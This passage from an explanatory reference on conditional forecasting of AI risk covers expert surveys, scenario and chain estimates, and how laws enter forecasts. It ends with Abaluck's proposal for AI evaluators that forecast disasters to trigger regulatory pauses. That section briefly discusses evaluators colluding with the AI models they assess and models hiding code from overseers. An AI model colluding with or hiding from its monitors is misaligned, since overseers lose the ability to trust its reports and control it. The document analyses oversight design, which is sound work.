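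The evidence for the ranking is weak. The 25% in the worked example came from one of the eight superforecasters who rated that question, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. None of the differences between questions was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Only four to six experts rated each question.

The study's main claim is that questions from interviews, at least those with a 2030 deadline, were nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms. But most of the interview questions in the comparison had already passed a screening round that included the same eight superforecasters, while the researchers had chosen the platform questions for their popularity. The screening could explain some of the interview questions' advantage.

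The question about aligned AI asked forecasters to assume that no capable and aligned system exists by 2070, a condition meant to describe a missing defence. The experts on average raised their probability of extinction by about half, but the superforecasters lowered theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AI as a sign that there might be no very powerful AI at all. To ask about the defence alone, the question writer has to include the capability in the condition too, as in "if AI passes the test and no defence is working".

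Trees also grow quickly, since four yes/no events make 16 possible futures and ten would make 1,024. Seven of the superforecasters worked through all 16 for four of the top questions. On average, they gave a 2.8% chance to a future in which AI had killed over a million people and experts also considered extinction-level pathogens feasible. In that future, they put the chance of extinction at 6.2%, up from 0.94%.

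The starting figure rose from 0.25% in the main survey of July 2023 to 0.94% in this one, which ran in early 2024, partly because one person's forecast rose from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds because of events between the surveys or because they had thought through the scenarios.

The eight superforecasters were also unusual in having spent months debating AI risk with worried experts, in a project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. In that project, the sceptical side put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and the worried side at 20%. Every sceptic in the tree study was a superforecaster and nearly every worried participant was an expert, so the table can't show whether the two columns differ because of forecasting skill, professional knowledge or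 prior opinion.

### Scenarios

The condition can also be a whole scenario. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, used scenarios of AI progress in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Panellists assumed a scenario and estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

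| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which fits 2050 and 2100 but not 2030, when the ratio is larger because the base is very small. The gap between the scenarios is 0.92 percentage points by 2030 and 8 by 2100, so a planner who looked only at ratios would misjudge when rapid progress adds the most risk.

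The same wave included a question about losses from cybercrime reported to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, about 52% more. In the rapid scenario, experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. This question will be much easier to resolve than the one about catastrophe because the FBI publishes the figure. But the figure also depends on how often victims report crimes, which could change without any change in AI or defences.

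Scenarios are quick to use because one description can serve for dozens of questions, but each forecaster fills in whatever the description leaves out, including the defences. In their written explanations, panellists broadly agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity. An expert who expects such rules and one who doesn't could still give the same probability if they also disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Readers therefore can't tell from the answers what either expert thinks a defence would achieve.

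Another study made the defence part of the scenario. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after learning what the others think. According to MIT Sloan, the experts judged 24 types of AI risk for 2025 to 2030 under two scenarios. In one, governments and organisations carry on as they are, and in the other they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Without those efforts, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the chances of the harms stayed above 10% even with mitigation. That doesn't show how much the mitigation would help, because a fall from 40% to 11% and one from 12% to 11% both end above 10%.

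LEAP's ninth wave also split one forecast into whether an event will happen and, if so, when. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying gives roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031, but these figures are approximate because the product of two medians isn't generally the median of the products. This two-step format would suit a defence that is unlikely ever to work and so has no median date.

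To turn the scenario forecasts into an overall risk, a reader needs to know how likely each scenario is. LEAP's first wave, in 2025, asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, with a moderate scenario in between. In the comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers objected that the panellists had never given those probabilities.

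In an invented example, a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to say "rapid". If it doesn't, they expect 10% to say so. The average share they expect to say "rapid" is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, and the most likely share is 10%. The forecaster could therefore reasonably answer 10%, 20% or 26% with the same beliefs about AI, depending on how they read the question.

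The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its post to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The post now describes the question correctly, but nobody can know what respondents thought it meant when they answered it.

Asking about a future vote is useful because the institute can count the votes in 2030, when people may still be arguing about whether progress was rapid. A survey could ask forecasters for both their own probability and the vote they expect, and score only their prediction of the vote. As things stand, the 23% and 28% shouldn't be used as weights for the catastrophe forecasts.

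### Chains of conditional steps

In a chain, forecasters estimate the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier steps have happened, then multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the final outcome. The best-known chain about AI is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070.

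| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI systems that can plan and act strategically become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
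| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The main objection to such estimates is what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". A forecaster can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing the path to it into enough steps, because people hesitate to give any one step a probability close to 100%. Six steps at 70% each give a combined probability of 12%, compared with 53% for six steps at 90%, so a forecaster who is slightly too cautious at every step can produce a final estimate that is far too low. A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

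Forecasters may also estimate the later steps without properly assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Yudkowsky's example is Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Silver got by multiplying the chances of clearing six hurdles, at roughly 50% each. But a candidate who has cleared four hurdles is stronger than he looked at the start, so the later probabilities should have been higher. Trump did win the nomination, though a single outcome can't show that the 2% estimate was wrong.

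Defenders of chains can reply that the multiplication is correct whenever the numbers really are conditional, so the fault lies in the numbers people supply. One check is to estimate the same outcome with two or three broader steps. If the total changes a lot, the forecaster has to work out which version reflects what they believe. Assuming that the earlier steps happened doesn't always make later ones more likely. In Carlsmith's chain, $1 trillion of damage would show that the AI systems were dangerous and hard to control, but it might also frighten governments into building defences. His 40% for the fifth step has to account for both effects. A chain does at least show where two people disagree. Someone who accepts his other five estimates but puts the fifth step at 80% gets double his total.

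Chains can include quantities as well as probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each model calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. The condition is an AI system's score on a benchmark, so the models estimate how much damage to expect if AI can do tasks of a given difficulty.

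Small changes in several factors can greatly change the total damage, because the factors are multiplied together. In a hypothetical case, 100 attackers each try 10 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers by 20%, attempts per attacker by 50%, the success rate from 2% to 3% and the damage per success by 20%, the total more than triples to $64.8 million, though no factor has grown by more than half. Errors multiply in the same way, so someone who estimates all four factors 25% too high will overstate the total by 144%.

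To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers first set a baseline for attackers with little or no help from it. For one of the nine models, they ran a Delphi study in which nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. They also used language models to simulate experts, because asking people to estimate every number in nine models would take a great deal of time. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from each expert's range for every factor and multiplies them. This gives a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure.

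In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time already raised the expected damage. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts but often gave lower estimates for quantities, and they were more certain. Nobody has yet observed the true values, so we can't tell which group was wrong. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

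They attempted the models because AI companies typically test for a dangerous capability and add safeguards when a system passes a threshold, but don't estimate the risk itself. The companies therefore can't say how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough. In a model of this kind, a safeguard that halves either the number of attackers or their success rate halves the expected damage, which lets people compare the two kinds of safeguard by cost. The comparison depends on the accuracy of the estimates, and it assumes that blocked attackers don't switch to another route.

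### Structured groups

A small group can spend longer on one question than a panel can, and its members can correct each other. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Participants study the evidence and make a first estimate, discuss their reasons, and then revise their estimates. The organiser averages the final answers. Unlike some versions of Delphi, the method doesn't push the group towards a consensus.

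Workshop participants forecast who would build the first AI system that speeds up research on AI algorithms tenfold, assuming that such a system first appears in the United States by 2035. The project would count as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished product. On average, participants gave a government-led project a 34% chance. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%.

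The 34% is the chance of a government-led project if the tenfold system appears in the United States by 2035, not the chance that the system appears. If a reader gave that condition a 50% chance, the chance of both the system and a government-led project would be 17%. In answer to a second conditional question, the participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control the project if the government led it. Multiplying 46% by 34% gives about a 16% chance that the project would be government-led and controlled by those agencies, still assuming the system appears in the United States by 2035.

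Participants also gave 90% intervals, which show how unsure each person was of their own probability rather than how much answers varied between people. On average, these intervals ran from 11% to 61%. They are hard to check, because the event will either happen or not, and neither outcome can show whether its probability was 11% or 61%. It is probably best to read them as a warning that more evidence could move the estimate a long way.

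Final estimates stayed close to the first ones after the discussion. The organisers had supplied a record of 35 earlier American innovations, in which the government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the past developments in AI, so a participant's estimate depended heavily on which group of cases they thought most relevant. The workshop's definition of the system would also be hard to apply. In principle, it requires an experiment in which some research teams work for ten weeks without modern AI and others for one week with the new system. The organisers accept that nobody may ever run this experiment, in which case a panel of experts would have to decide whether a system meets the definition.

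### The coherence test

Conditional answers leave a forecaster open to contradicting themselves, and a reader can check for this without waiting for any outcome. By the law of total probability, a forecaster's conditional answers, weighted by the probability of each condition, have to reproduce their unconditional answer:

P(U) = P(U|c) × P(c) + P(U|not c) × P(not c)

The conditional answers, weighted by the probability of each condition, have to add up to the unconditional answer. With more than two conditions, this requires that exactly one of them come true. LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios don't meet this requirement on their own, because progress could also be moderate. The workshop's participants also split the government-led project into five forms, such as a consortium or a single private contractor. Their average probabilities for the five forms were 14%, 9%, 4%, 4% and 3%, which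 add up to the overall 34%.

Forecasters in the tree survey gave only three of the four probabilities in the formula, and the fourth, P(U|not c), was calculated from them. Contradictions could therefore be detected only when the calculated figure was impossible. If P(U|c) × P(c) was not smaller than P(U), the software prompted the forecaster to revise. In the later exercise with 16 futures, the researchers showed each superforecaster the overall probability that their answers implied.

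The published averages from that survey would fail the test if they were one person's answers. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%. On average, they gave a 16% chance that AI would shut many people out of ordinary life, and said this would make extinction 13.4 times as likely. That puts extinction at 3.35% if the event happens. But then

P(U and c) = 0.16 × 3.35% = 0.54%

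This chance of extinction together with the event is more than twice the overall chance of extinction, which is impossible because the overall chance includes it. For the total to be right, the chance of extinction without the event would have to be about −0.3%.

A forecaster who makes the mistake of giving "extinction and the event" a higher probability than "extinction" is certain to score worse than they could have. If they gave 0.54% for the first and 0.25% for the second, for example, giving 0.395% for both would earn a better total Brier score whatever happened. The gain would be tiny with probabilities this small, but it can be substantial with larger ones.

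The survey's averages do not necessarily mean that any superforecaster contradicted themselves, because different people account for most of each average. The one who expected a hundredfold increase in risk gave the event only a 0.5% chance. The other seven gave it an 18% chance on average, and on average expected it to leave the risk unchanged. The seven therefore account for almost all of the 16% average probability, and the one accounts for most of the 13.4-fold average increase in risk.

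Averaging the joint probabilities avoids the problem. This method multiplies each forecaster's P(c) by their P(U|c) to get the probability that both happen, then divides the group's average of those products by its average P(c). If, for example, the seven had all given the event 18% and kept extinction at 0.27% whether or not it happened, the group's probability of extinction given the event would be 0.31%. That is about 1.2 times the overall 0.25%, compared with 13.4 times using the published average.

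## How legal restrictions enter the estimate

Forecasters can also use the law of total probability, which exposes contradictions between their answers, to account for legal restrictions that may or may not exist when the capability arrives. A legal restriction is a binding rule that limits building, releasing or using AI, or that requires someone to put a defence in place. In the power-grid question, it might ban the release of any model that passes the test, or require the operators to hold the 48-hour drill. Forecasters can assume that nothing will slow AI down, average over the laws that might pass, forecast a restriction as a separate event, or treat it as a reaction to the capability or to an accident. These choices lead to different estimates, and it isn't always clear which one was used in a published forecast.

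### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project models how quickly AI will automate its own development. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead announced in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that the group's forecasts would from then on assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that they hadn't been clear about this before. Their supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the group were explicitly assuming there would be none. Anyone who scores the older forecasts may therefore have to guess whether they allowed for slowdowns.

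In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This condition is looser than the one from August. At the end of November, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic, at least, is therefore no longer going as fast as is technically feasible, so the August condition has arguably failed already. Whether six weeks at one company is a "substantial" slowdown is debatable. No law required the pause, so estimates of the chance of a slowdown have to include voluntary ones too.

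Assuming no slowdowns separates a technical question from a political one, and it suits people who want to show what will happen if nobody acts. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in the same post, so they are assuming a future they hope to prevent. But a planner who needs to know what will happen has to account for the politics too.

In an invented example, the capability has a 60% chance of arriving by the cut-off without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. The forecaster gives a slowdown a 30% chance.

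P(C) = 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48

Here C stands for the capability arriving by the cut-off. Two people with the same beliefs could describe the capability differently, one reporting the 60% and calling it likely, the other reporting the 48% and calling it slightly unlikely. This makes some public disagreements hard to interpret. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi replied to the AI Futures Project that he put the probability of the same milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He didn't attach a condition to that figure, but he added that collective action to limit AI progress would lengthen the timelines, which suggests that he was also leaving slowdowns out.

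Forecasters can avoid the problem by publishing a forecast for each outcome of the condition. In Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, 15 forecasters predicted that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work) would arrive in May 2030 if three AI labs constrained capabilities and in April 2028 if they didn't. The labs didn't, so Metaculus annulled the 2030 forecast, but readers could still see how much the forecasters thought the date depended on the condition.

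A forecaster also has to use the same condition throughout a calculation. If they combine arrival dates that assume no slowdown with readiness figures that account for the slowdowns they expect, the result is not a valid estimate for either scenario.

### Averaging over laws that may or may not pass

L is the event that a law requiring a defence passes in time to matter. The forecaster estimates the defence's readiness with L and without it, then averages the two estimates, weighting each by the probability of that case.

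P(ready|C) = P(L|C) × P(ready|C, L) + P(not L|C) × P(ready|C, not L)

As an invented example, suppose that if the capability arrives, the law has a 40% chance of being in force. The defence has a 60% chance of being ready in time with the law and a 25% chance without it.

P(ready|C) = 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.39

The 35-point gap between 60% and 25% doesn't measure the law's effect, partly because governments tend to pass laws after seeing signs of danger.

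Companies do some of what a law would require even without one, so the chance of readiness without a law isn't zero. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring the pace of its AI development. The company redacted the most important evidence from their report, saying it was proprietary. Requirements for independent audits were developing slowly, and companies decided how much access outside auditors got. A forecaster estimating the effect of an audit law should compare it with this kind of partial, voluntary audit.

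The weight on the law has to be P(L|C), its chance in futures where the capability arrives, which can be quite different from its overall chance. In the slowdown example, the forecaster put the overall chance of a slowdown at 30%. But the capability arrives in 48% of futures, and only 6% of futures have both the capability and a slowdown, so P(L|C) is 0.06 / 0.48, or 12.5%. Using 30% would more than double the weight on slowdowns. A law that obliges someone to build a defence may instead be more likely in futures where the capability arrives, since a frightening capability can be the reason it passes.

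### Passage and force

A law that has passed may not be in force when the forecast window ends. If that is true of half the laws in the example, the 40% splits into 20% for laws in force by then and 20% for laws passed but not yet in force.

| State of the law when it is needed | Chance, given the capability | Chance that the defence is ready | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
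| Passed but not in force | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Not passed | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.32 |

The estimate falls from 39% to 32%. The middle row assumes that a law does nothing until it takes effect, which slightly understates its effect because some companies prepare early. If early preparation raised the figure in that row to 35%, the total would be 34%. The correction is right only if the 60% described a law in force. If the forecaster had already lowered that figure to allow for late laws, the correction would count the delay twice.

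Gaps of this size are common in AI law. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the enforcement powers in Article 93 were due to take effect only in August 2026. The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, so a law's start date also has to be forecast. In Illinois, audits of AI developers begin in 2028. If a dangerous capability arrived in January 2027 and the window was one year, the audits would start just after the window closed.

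Even a law that takes effect inside the window can come too late to affect the outcome. If a new duty starts eleven months into a 12-month window, operators have only one month to comply before the window closes. The forecaster should therefore define L as the law being in force by a stated date that leaves people enough time to act on it.

### A restriction as the event to forecast

In LEAP's ninth wave, experts and superforecasters estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. If 2028 passes without a restriction, the experts' figures imply roughly a one-in-three chance of one by 2030, because (0.50 − 0.25)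 / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33.

None of these figures can serve as P(L|C), because they cover any restriction on the release of any AI system, whether or not a particular capability has arrived. Restricting a model's release also doesn't oblige anyone to build a defence.

Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They saw the Article 93 powers as the earliest plausible trigger. Those who expected a later restriction argued that companies' voluntary restraint replaces state action, and that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a product, not whether a company may publish it.

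On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Sekulich (2026), in *Anthropic suspends new AI tools over US government security concerns*, reported that the directive came days after Fable 5's public release. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

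This restriction didn't count for LEAP, because the question was about a model's initial release and these models were already out. Most people would probably still call it a government restricting an AI model on safety grounds. The panellists who expected governments to act only after release were right in this case, but the restriction came much sooner than a forecast of 2030 or later might suggest.

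The next candidate came within two weeks. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. OpenAI agreed, and Fortune (2026) reported that the government had to clear each customer first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a source confirmed on 7 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI released the model publicly about two weeks after announcing the limited launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

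This time the government acted before release and on security grounds, but it asked the company rather than ordering it. The Forecasting Research Institute had said it would watch the news about GPT-5.6 for actions that met its criteria. If "restricting" a release requires a binding order, a request that the company chose to follow isn't enough. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that later in the year Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public. That was Google's own decision, so it doesn't help resolve a question about governments.

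Two questions on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money, show how much a question's wording affects which events count. *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* counts only legal requirements, whether or not the model is already out. *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release* counts a delay or withdrawal under pressure from the US government, even without a legal order. The table applies each question's criteria to the three events, ignoring which companies the questions name.

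| Event in 2026 | LEAP: restriction on initial release | Manifold: legal requirement | Manifold: government pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive on Anthropic's models | No, already released | Yes | Yes |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | Depends on whether a request counts | No, not a legal requirement | Yes |
| Google withholds Gemini 4 Argon | No, company's choice | No | No |

In June, the question about legal requirements stood at 40% and the one about government pressure at 20%. The pressure figure seems like it should be the higher one, since almost any US order that forced OpenAI to withdraw a model would also count as pressure. The legal question also covers xAI and governments outside the United States, which could explain part of the gap. But both questions had very little trading, so the prices are weak evidence of what anyone believed.

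The timing criterion mattered more than a question writer could easily have guessed. The page for the second Manifold question quotes an Axios report in which an official said that the administration sent the export-control letter after failing to get Anthropic to pause the release. If the letter had gone out a few days earlier, much the same order could have resolved LEAP's question. The order already settles whether a government can take a dangerous model away from its users, but a forecast about controls before release may not be resolved for years.

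### Restrictions that follow a capability or an incident

Some restrictions exist only because something alarming happened first. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause on leading AI development, held a two-day workshop on how such events and policies affect each other's chances. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts started from four imagined versions of the year 2030, including one in which society had agreed to limit AI and one in which humanity was extinct. They listed developments that would push the world towards each version, then forecast the chance of a policy given a warning event, or of a dangerous development given a policy.

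| Event | Condition | If the condition holds | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on computing power for training AI, by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 30% | 10% |
| AI agents repeatedly improve themselves | Restrictions on models calling themselves | 67% | 90% |
| AI agents repeatedly improve themselves | Those restrictions plus export controls on models | 60% | 90% |
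| More than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 | Limits on computing power | 68% | 51% |

The figures are medians, usually from five or six people. Metaculus described their resilience as low to moderate, meaning that new information could easily change them.

The condition in the first row, a "moderate catastrophe", covers any disaster that led a minister or other senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. Participants gave such a disaster an 80% chance of happening by 2030. The 30% is therefore an average over incidents ranging from those that might barely make the news to those that would dominate it for months, and a law is presumably much more likely after the most prominent ones.

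The restrictions in the second row would stop a language model from calling itself through its own API, the interface that software uses to reach it. An agent built on the model could then no longer keep rewriting the program around it. The export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to release an open-source model above a stated level of power. Metaculus took the fall from 90% to 67% as a reason to think that API restrictions could have a high impact. But participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027 and both policies together a 5% chance. Most futures with API restrictions therefore have export controls too. If one person had given all these numbers, the chance of self-improvement with API restrictions alone would be

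(0.07 × 0.67 − 0.05 × 0.60) / (0.07 − 0.05) = 0.0169 / 0.02 ≈ 0.85

So API restrictions alone would lower the chance only from 90% to about 85%, and most of the fall to 67% comes from futures that have both policies. The calculation is rough, because medians from small groups may be inconsistent with each other and rounding matters a lot when the denominator is 2%. But it shows that a forecast conditional on one policy also reflects any other policies likely to accompany it.

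The pair in the first row can go into an estimate of P(L|C). Suppose, for illustration, that the capability brings an 80% chance of a warning incident, and that the workshop's figures apply to the law in question. Then

P(L|C) = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26

Given the earlier readiness figures of 60% with the law and 25% without it, the defence has a 34% chance of being ready. That is still optimistic for a short window, because an incident in the sixth month of a 12-month window leaves only six months for the law to pass, take effect and change what people do.

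Governments can move much faster when they already have the powers they need. The June directive reached Anthropic within days of Fable 5's release because it used export controls, which didn't require a new law. By contrast, Axios reported that political infighting delayed an executive order that month by weeks, even though the order only instructed agencies to set up a voluntary testing protocol. For forecasts covering a few months, I would give separate probabilities for the use of an existing power and the passage of a new law, and put very little weight on the new law.

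### Whether a restriction makes readiness more likely

A single legal restriction can slow the spread of a capability, require someone to build a defence, and keep defenders from tools they need. A law that makes DNA companies screen their orders mainly affects the defence. The directive on Anthropic's models denied them to defenders as well as attackers. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026) reported that the government approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model two weeks after effectively banning it. During those two weeks, anyone already using an open-weight model to attack systems could continue.

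The constant-rate model from earlier, 1 − 2^(−w/m), can compare these effects. The changes to the window and the median time are invented.

| What the restriction does | Window | Median time to readiness | Chance of being ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 24 months | 29% |
| Slows the spread of the capability | 15 months | 24 months | 35% |
| Obliges operators to work on the defence | 12 months | 18 months | 37% |
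| Keeps tools from defenders | 12 months | 36 months | 21% |
| Slows the spread and keeps tools from defenders | 15 months | 36 months | 25% |
| All three | 15 months | 27 months | 32% |

In this model, a restriction helps only if it lengthens the window by a larger proportion than it lengthens the defenders' work. In the fifth row, attackers wait 25% longer but defenders need 50% more time, so the restriction does net harm. For a defence that takes two years, losing a tool for two weeks would barely change the result, but a permanent ban could change it significantly.

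Regional rules may similarly hold back defenders, who have to wait when companies release models late in their region. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, examines 375 model releases to see how far regulation was responsible when companies released models late in those places or not at all. The report is a useful place to look for a base rate for such delays.

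Delaying the capability's first arrival, as distinct from slowing its spread, improves the chance that the defence will be ready in time only if defenders use the delay to work on it. If nobody starts on the defence until the capability arrives, that chance is unchanged.

Even then, the conditional probability can fail to reflect a law's benefit. Suppose that, in the first example in this reference, a law cuts the capability's chance of arriving by the cut-off from 40% to 20% and changes nothing else. The defence still has a 30% chance of being ready if the capability arrives, but the chance of having the capability without the defence falls from 28% to 14%. A planner comparing laws therefore needs both the conditional probability and the chance of having the capability without the defence.

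Limits on computing power could also change who builds AI. Workshop participants thought the limits would lead to more developers at the frontier, because the leaders couldn't pull ahead by using more computing power. Having more developers could intensify the race. The group that discussed this concluded that the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh that risk, but the forecasts alone don't establish this. Forecasters therefore need a reason to think the slowdown matters more before they raise the chance of readiness because of a law.

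### Forecasts as a regulatory trigger

So far the law has been an input to the forecast, but in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that regulators act on the forecast probability of a disaster. He objects to rules that apply only once an AI system has shown a dangerous capability, because tests may measure the wrong thing or the danger may arrive before the test result does.

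Under his proposal, a government agency or an outside body working for it would run several forecasting systems built on advanced AI models. These "evaluators" would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company's current and planned work continued. A probability above a set threshold would trigger regulatory oversight, most naturally a pause in development and a long human audit. Work could resume once the evaluators had, for a fixed period, forecast a lower probability of disaster if it resumed.

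Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a prediction market contract. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI makes a future model, GPT-7, generally available before June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

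To stop evaluators from colluding with the models they evaluate, Abaluck would have the agency use models from different developers and not tell the companies which ones. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in sealed environments and release only their probabilities, while their explanations would go only to regulators. Companies that hid information would face penalties that could include losing permission to train or release models. Abaluck accepts that it is probably impossible to guarantee that AI models won't hide code. He also wants human superforecasters to supplement the evaluators until the evaluators have proved as accurate.

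He doesn't set a threshold, saying only that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. Wherever the threshold is set, poor calibration near it would do harm. Suppose the regulator sets it at 1% a year for one kind of disaster. If the evaluators estimate 0.5% when the true chance is 2%, work continues at twice the accepted risk. If they estimate 2% when the true chance is 0.5%, they stop work that the rule was meant to allow, and perhaps deprive defenders of better tools. An evaluator that never gives an estimate below 1%, however safe the situation, would make the pause permanent.

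Errors of this size are hard to detect. If a calibrated evaluator made 200 independent forecasts of 0.5%, one disaster would occur on average. If the true chance were 2%, there would still be one or none about 9% of the time. Collecting 200 one-year forecasts of the same disaster would also take 200 years, and at a true chance of 2%, about four disasters would happen along the way. Abaluck therefore wants to check the evaluators on events that happen more often, such as model release dates, benchmark results and minor security incidents. This would catch a generally poor forecaster, but a system can be accurate about events with a 30% chance and still be wrong by a factor of four about events with a 0.5% chance.

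The trigger would also hide some of the evaluators' mistakes. When a forecast exceeds the threshold, the pause stops the work that the forecast assumed would continue, so the forecast is void. Only forecasts below the threshold get tested against what happens, so an evaluator that raised false alarms every few months might never have one proved wrong.

Combining several risks adds another source of error. Abaluck suggests that the headline number might be the highest of the separate risks. Suppose there are five risks, each with a true chance of 0.5%, and each forecast is independently equally likely to be half or double the truth. There is a 97% chance that at least one forecast reaches 1% and triggers the pause. With perfect forecasts, the headline number would be 0.5%, although the combined risk is almost 2.5%. Averaging several evaluators' forecasts of each risk before taking the highest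 would reduce false alarms, provided the evaluators don't share the same errors, but the headline number still wouldn't reflect the combined risk.

Abaluck concedes that a regulator would ideally know how much each possible response would reduce the risk. Forecasts of that reduction would depend heavily on the details of the response. He writes that the forecasts in his proposal can indicate that some action is needed, but not which action is right.

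## Why a conditional probability is not the effect of a policy

A regulator choosing a response needs to know how much each option would reduce the risk. Forecasters can estimate the chance of harm if a law passes and the chance if it doesn't, but the difference between the two may not be the law's effect, even when both forecasts are perfect. Governments are more likely to act where the danger is already high, so the passing of a law is evidence of greater danger even if the law helps.

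### A law that helps but looks harmful

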